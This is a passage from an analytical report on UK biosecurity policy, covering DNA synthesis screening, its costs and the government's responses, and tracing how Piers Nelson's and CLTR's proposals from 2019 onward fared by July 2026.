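Suppliers check both the sequence and the customer. Software typically compares the order with the genetic code of known dangerous pathogens, and a specialist reviews anything it flags. The supplier also verifies who is ordering and looks for warning signs. The two checks support each other, because a vaccine researcher may have a good reason to order a flagged sequence, and an order that looks harmless may come from a buyer who cannot explain what it is for.

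Most suppliers belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members commit to both checks, but membership is voluntary.

AI can also make screening harder by designing sequences that do not closely resemble any known threat, which are harder to detect by comparison with known threats. Zakaria cites Microsoft researchers who showed that screening software could miss some harmful AI-generated sequences. Developers responded with better detection methods, and newer software also tries to predict what a sequence does. Stewart refers to a study which suggested that updated programs could catch most of the sequences that current AI tools can disguise. It is unclear whether screening can keep up with future tools.

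NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes Google DeepMind's SynthID Bio, a proof of concept that watermarks AI-designed proteins without harming their function. The watermark could give suppliers more confidence about where a design came from, but only if the developer of the biological AI tool had added it.

### From guidance to a legal duty

In October 2023, CLTR ran a workshop for DSIT with academics, officials and companies on how to put screening into practice. In their report on it, Nelson and Rose recommended that the government act in four steps. First, it would issue guidance on checking sequences and customers and on reporting suspicious orders. Second, it would provide shared resources, such as databases for screening and for suspicious orders. Third, it would support performance standards and exercises to find out which methods work best. Last, it would make screening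 a legal requirement, with financial incentives to help companies comply.

The order of the steps matters because a company can hardly comply with a duty to report suspicious orders if it does not know whom to tell, one of the problems Nelson raised in 2020. But it also lets suppliers who do not want to screen carry on as before until the last step.

The government took the first step in October 2024, when DSIT published its voluntary *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*. The UK was the second country to publish such guidance. The government said that wider access to synthetic DNA "may present a small increase in biosecurity risk", and that it wanted to promote screening while supporting legitimate use.

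### The economic case

CLTR published a cost-benefit analysis of screening for the UK in December 2025. Twist Bioscience credits the analysis's annexes to Paul-Enguerrand Fady, Nelson, Richard Bruns and Isaac Heron. According to *Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026), the main result is that screening yields about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent.

Any figure of this kind depends on how likely a man-made outbreak is, how much damage it would do and how much screening reduces the chance of one. The last of these can determine whether screening is worth its cost. Suppose, using illustrative numbers that do not come from the analysis, that screening costs the UK £10 million a year and a severe pandemic would cost it £350 billion. Screening would then return £3.50 per £1 spent if it cut the yearly chance of such a pandemic by one in 10,000, but only about 88p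 if it cut the chance by one in 40,000.

Nobody can measure a change that small, so the estimate depends heavily on expert judgement about rare events. Someone who accepted Montague's argument that weak actors would fail anyway would choose a much lower number. But the example also shows that screening can pay for itself even if it achieves very little, because the possible damage is so large, and that point deserves more weight than the exact ratio.

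*Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (Zakaria, Franchi and colleagues, 2026) compares voluntary guidance, conditions on research funding and mandatory rules. Bruns also worked on this study, so it is not fully independent of the British one.

### The government's response

In January 2026, a member of the House of Lords asked for the government's view of CLTR's analysis. Vallance replied on 11 February that CLTR had been invited to present it in January to DSIT and to members of an advisory panel on responsible innovation, to which CLTR belongs. He agreed that synthetic DNA and RNA are important to the economy and said that DSIT was monitoring the voluntary guidance. He neither accepted nor disputed the £3.50 figure.

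On 9 July, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the Lords that screening would be voluntary "initially" but that the government was looking at what it could regulate. Five days later, the UK Government published *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), a progress report on the strategy. It had surveyed how widely people were using the guidance and aimed to decide within 12 months whether to give it legal force. It also planned to explore legislation on the risks from AI-enabled biological capabilities, which suggests that ministers no longer considered it too early to think about regulating BTs.

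In August, The Star reported that one option was to amend existing laws to require suppliers to verify that their customers were legitimate and report worrying orders to the authorities. By then Andy Burnham had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister and disbanded the government's technology department, which had been responsible for the decision. The UK has come closer to the legal duty Nelson and Rose recommended, but has promised only to decide whether to adopt one.

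### Cost, research and suppliers who do not screen

Suppliers object to the cost of screening, particularly if their competitors avoid it. Franz and colleagues reply that free software has made compliance much cheaper and that a legal requirement would end the advantage of not screening. They also doubt that large companies could use the rules to shut out small ones, because the market is fragmented and the rules could allow for different kinds of business. These are good answers, but suppliers must still pay specialists to examine false alarms, which is a reason for the government to provide the shared databases and financial help that Nelson and Rose proposed.

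Scientists could also face delays and paperwork, a concern that supporters of screening take seriously. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the funder Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030, including that legitimate customers can still get genetic material cheaply and easily.

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national policy that requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from approved suppliers that screen orders. It takes effect in stages over 340 days. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays American specialists' reactions from the journal Science. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomed the change from voluntary to verified screening, but doubted whether the agency in charge would get enough money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expected a huge amount of extra work for biosafety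 officers. Their concerns support the British plan to build the infrastructure first, provided the government does build it.

The hardest objection is that an attacker needs only one supplier who does not screen. The American policy leaves out privately funded buyers, a gap that only Congress can close, NTI argues in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* A British law would have a similar problem with suppliers abroad. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) offers a partial answer. If foreign companies must screen to sell to American customers, many may start screening without a treaty. The UK is a smaller market with less leverage of its own, so it has good reason to align its rules with those of the United States and the European Union.

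Even then, coverage would be incomplete. Monrad and colleagues aim for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and for enough secrecy that an attacker cannot easily tell which suppliers are lax. Laboratories can also make DNA on benchtop machines. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* identifies these machines as a gap in national and international rules. The new American policy covers only newly sold machines, and it encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back old ones. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, who pointed this out, considers screening necessary but only one of many measures. She also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in a natural or man-made pandemic.

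## Her advice to Parliament and government, and what the UK has done

Nelson was advising Parliament before COVID-19. In July 2019 the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy opened an inquiry into how the government dealt with infectious diseases and bioweapons. The government had published its first Biological Security Strategy a year earlier. On 23 August, fifteen researchers and practitioners met in Oxford to decide what to tell the committee. In four hours they narrowed 46 ideas to eight and then to four. Nelson was first author of the resulting submission, *UK Government's approach to emerging infectious diseases and bioweapons* (Nelson, Bonsall and colleagues, 2019).

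### The 2019 submission

Nelson and colleagues found several gaps in the 2018 strategy. It left out some risks of leaving the European Union, such as shortages of medical supplies and changes to how the UK shared data on outbreaks. It did not cover attacks on biological data, although hackers had targeted patients' genetic records at Genomics England that year. It also had no plan for mapping dual-use research. The group wanted a way to check whether departments were carrying out the strategy, with a continuing role for Parliament. LSE IDEAS, a centre at the London School of Economics, similarly complained that the strategy lacked detail on implementation, according to UK Parliament's *Biosecurity and national security*.

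The four recommendations were mostly about who should be responsible and who should talk to whom. The Home Office would appoint a liaison officer as a "human bridge" between biologists and the police and intelligence agencies. The officer would also get to know people in do-it-yourself laboratories and help the Home Office work with the health and environment departments. The role was based on that of an FBI agent whose job was to build partnerships with life scientists.

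Under the proposal, a Home Office minister would take ultimate responsibility for dual-use research and technology, possibly with an independent regulator below them. The government had assigned some other national risks to specific departments, but no one was responsible for this one. Researchers, funders and journal editors were also unsure which of them was meant to provide oversight.

A Biosecurity Leadership Council would bring scientists, companies and officials together, with one chair from inside government and one from outside. It would give policymakers expert advice, explain policy to the people it affects, and map the country's biological risks.

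Finally, Nelson and colleagues proposed a National Centre for Biosecurity and Biosafety. British institutions trained their staff well in biosafety, the prevention of accidents, but taught them much less about deliberate misuse. The centre would write protocols and teaching materials and try to change habits, including how laboratories report accidents. Its model was the national centre that works to reduce the use of animals in research.

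None of the four ideas concerned AI. They were modest and suited the problem, but three of them overlapped. The liaison officer, the council and the centre would all have connected scientists with officials, and the group did not say which to choose if the government would pay for only one.

A general election followed in December 2019, and the next Parliament's committee reported a year later. Its members wanted a minister to report to Parliament annually on how well the country was prepared for its most serious risks. The government did not promise this in its reply, printed in the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy's *Biosecurity and national security* (2021). Ministers said they were reviewing their whole approach to risk and listed the documents they already published.

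### *Future Proof*

Three months later, CLTR published *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021), a report on extreme risks. Nelson, Gregory Lewis and Piers Millett contributed to its biosecurity section. All three worked at FHI and had signed the 2019 submission, and Nelson also sat on CLTR's board. She deserves some of the credit for the biosecurity proposals, but she was not a lead author, and other people contributed to the section on AI.

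The report's main biosecurity proposal was to make one body responsible for preparing for every kind of biological threat, at a cost of about £1 million a year. Ideally this would be a new National Centre for Biosecurity, which the joint committee had also supported but the government had not accepted. The centre would set strategy, counter biological weapons and help bring new defences into use, a more ambitious role than the 2019 submission had proposed for it. Alternatively, the new UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) could take the role if it adopted the same priorities.

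The contributors also wanted a £3 million prize for software that turns metagenomic data into results a doctor can use. They estimated that sequencing would cost roughly £100 a sample, and said it would have shown immediately that COVID-19 came from a new relative of the SARS virus. They again recommended DNA screening, as well as the council and the liaison officer, which would together cost £1 million a year, but they dropped the proposal for a minister for dual-use research.

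Ord and colleagues do not explain how they reached these costs, and some look too low. A million pounds a year pays for a small office. One of the proposed centre's tasks was to treat bioweapons as a threat comparable to nuclear weapons, and it is hard to see how a small office could do that.

Several of the ideas were as much FHI's as Nelson's. Nine months earlier, in *Integrated Review* (Bostrom, 2020), the institute's founder had proposed the same council and liaison officer, as well as a National Institute for Biological Security, to the government's review of security and foreign policy.

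### The 2023 strategy

In February 2022 the Cabinet Office asked for evidence to help it write a new strategy, and the government received 118 responses. Nelson, Rose and colleagues from Cambridge and elsewhere contributed to the consultation, then took part in discussions with the Cabinet Office's biological security team. They describe this in *Response to the UK Government's refreshed Biological Security Strategy (BSS)* (Rose, Nelson and colleagues, 2023), which came out within days of the strategy.

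In the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Publication of the refreshed Biological Security Strategy*, Nelson called the strategy "much-needed", praised its accountability measures and said it now needed "sustained resourcing and prioritisation".

The joint response was more probing. Rose and colleagues could not tell whether any of the £1.5 billion a year that ministers had announced was new money. They wanted measurable targets for each of the strategy's 15 outcomes by September 2023. They asked how the government would regulate risky biotechnology at home if it meant to lead the world in responsible innovation, and suggested a formal commitment to look at rules for DNA screening. They also wanted better evidence on measures other than drugs and vaccines, which may arrive long after an outbreak begins.

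They also listed commitments that matched their organisations' recommendations, including a lead minister, regular exercises, metagenomic surveillance and a Biosecurity Leadership Council. They traced only the council to the 2019 submission.

### Sophie Rose's evidence on AI

Rose represented CLTR on 30 April 2024, when the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee took oral evidence on engineering biology, the design of biological systems using engineering principles. Piers Millett, who by then ran an international biosecurity organisation, appeared with her. The transcript is the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2024).

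A peer asked how plausible it was that people outside governments could engineer a bioweapon with AI's help. Rose answered that the category was too broad, because a well-funded terrorist group and an average individual have very different abilities. Making a known pathogen worse was a sophisticated task, and she did not expect a biology undergraduate to manage it. A BT could supply one useful piece of information, but an attacker would still have to complete every other step.

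She also discussed laboratory work, which the early RAND and OpenAI experiments had not tested. Experiments often fail for reasons a beginner cannot see, so the beginner usually has to ask someone more senior. A chatbot that could answer such questions immediately, and look at pictures of the results, might remove an obstacle that stops many people. She was right about what researchers should study next, although the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues later found no clear benefit.

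Rose thought it was too early to regulate AI for these risks. She wanted the AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, to test models repeatedly and compare the help they gave with what people could already find online. She also warned that companies would struggle to make a model refuse dangerous questions, because a malicious user's questions sound, up to a point, like a PhD student's.

Lord Lucas asked Nelson for her top three recommendations to the next government. She chose better risk assessment, a stepwise approach to DNA screening, and a process for overseeing dual-use research. She and her colleagues had complained about the lack of such oversight almost five years earlier.

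### What the UK has now

The UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report* covered the strategy's first two years. The government published a second report in July 2026, which can be compared with the main proposals Nelson had made or helped to make.

| Proposal | Position in July 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Minister for dual-use research (2019) | One lead minister for the whole strategy | Adopted in another form |
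| Biosecurity Leadership Council (2019, 2021) | Advisory panel on engineering biology | Adopted, then renamed |
| Liaison officer (2019, 2021) | None listed | Not adopted |
| National centre for training and safer habits (2019) | Network of government laboratories | Not adopted, despite the similar name |
| One body responsible for all biological threats (2021) | Cabinet Office coordinates; departments share the outcomes | Adopted in another form |
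| Plan for any severe pandemic (2020) | New strategy; some plans unfinished | Partly adopted |
| Metagenomic testing in hospitals (2020, 2021) | 18 NHS sites | Being adopted, without the prize |
| Compulsory DNA screening (2021) | Voluntary guidance | Undecided |

The government has gone further than Nelson and colleagues asked in 2019 by making a single minister responsible for the whole strategy, and it promised in 2023 that this minister would report to Parliament. But it has done less than they asked on responsibility for dual-use research. The 2026 report lists no minister or regulator specifically for such research, and it assigns work on responsible innovation to the now-disbanded DSIT. UK Research and Innovation has updated what it expects of the people it funds when someone could misuse their work, but this does not cover research funded by others.

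DSIT set up the leadership council in 2023. Nelson was a member, along with people from Google DeepMind, GSK and Oxford Nanopore, according to the UK Government's *UK Biosecurity Leadership Council*. The science minister was the only chair, although Nelson and colleagues had suggested joint leadership. They had also wanted a meeting place for everyone involved in UK biosecurity, but the council advised mainly on the responsible use of engineering biology. In January 2025 DSIT renamed it the Engineering Biology Responsible Innovation Advisory Panel.

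The council may have made the liaison officer less necessary. Millett told the Lords that scientists worried about a colleague or an odd request once had only an anonymous police tip line, which few would use unless they had a serious suspicion. Council members gave them a more informal way to raise concerns. He also said that the FBI's approach "does not scale to the UK", although he had signed the 2019 submission that presented an FBI agent as the model. A council of busy outsiders still cannot do everything a full-time officer could, such as visiting laboratories.

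The Network of National Biosecurity Centres has a different purpose from the similar-sounding training centre Nelson wanted. According to the UK Government's *Network of National Biosecurity Centres*, it will initially consist of three government facilities with high-containment laboratories and other capabilities for responding to outbreaks and attacks. Ministers have announced more than £1.83 billion for it, including £1 billion for the animal health site at Weybridge, which should be partly open from 2027 and complete by 2034. These laboratories are probably worth more to the country than a training centre would have been, but they don't solve the original problem, that scientists learn little about misuse.

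The Biothreats Radar combines government data with public sources to give officials a live picture of threats to people, animals and plants. Fourteen departments and agencies use it, and it was running during the 2026 hantavirus outbreak. In 2019, Nelson and colleagues called for continuous monitoring of risks, but they did not propose a system like this one.

Metagenomic surveillance is much closer to what she had in mind. The government had planned to expand a hospital programme for severe respiratory illness from 10 NHS trusts to as many as 30, and the programme had reached 18 sites by July 2026. Doctors there get a diagnosis in seven hours on average, while standard tests take two or three days. A linked national programme found microbes suspected of causing disease in over 90% of about 900 samples last winter. That is impressive for diagnosis, but it does not show that the system would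 recognise a pathogen no one has seen before. UKHSA also uses BTs to predict which strains of bird flu might jump to people, a limited version of the forecasting Nelson hoped for in 2020.

Nobody has launched the £3 million prize. The government's £2 million Biosecurity Frontiers competition covers some of the same technology, but it pays successful bidders to develop their ideas, whereas a prize would pay only for a finished result.

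The Pandemic Preparedness Strategy of March 2026 has about £1 billion in funding and is a clear improvement on planning for influenza alone. Officials have tested a plan for respiratory diseases but still have to adapt it for diseases that spread by other routes. They are also preparing a draft bill for use in any pandemic. In Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic exercise in UK history, thousands of people responded to an invented enterovirus whose details the designers had kept secret. Nelson recommended this kind of exercise. Its value will depend on what ministers do with the findings, which are due this winter.

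The government considers itself on track to meet all its medium-term commitments by 2028, but many of its aims for the coming year are to "explore", "develop" or "continue" something. The measurable targets Rose and colleagues asked for in 2023 would make its claim easier to check.

### Evidence of influence

The leadership council is the strongest evidence for Nelson's influence on the strategy. She and her colleagues proposed a body with that name in 2019, the government created one four years later, and she and Millett joined it. But she and her colleagues had modelled their proposal on the government's existing Synthetic Biology Leadership Council, so officials could have thought of the idea themselves.

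DNA screening provides better evidence, because DSIT's guidance came after CLTR's workshop for the department and matched the first step Nelson and Rose had recommended. The later invitation to present the cost-benefit analysis shows that officials were still willing to hear the case, but it doesn't show that they were persuaded.

The other changes have explanations that are at least as good. COVID-19 had exposed the weakness of a plan built around influenza, and the joint committee had asked for a minister to report to Parliament. CLTR was also one of many respondents to the 2022 consultation. In *Submission of Evidence to the UK Biosecurity Strategy Call for Evidence*, Hobson, Sundaram and colleagues (2022) separately proposed a central organising body for biosecurity. Rose and colleagues welcomed the Biothreats Radar but did not list it among the commitments that reflected their own recommendations.

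The 2026 report mentions neither Nelson nor CLTR, but this is weak evidence about her influence because governments rarely credit their advisers in such documents. The liaison officer post is stronger evidence that her influence has been limited, because the government has still not created it, although Nelson helped to propose it twice and it would have cost less than £1 million a year.
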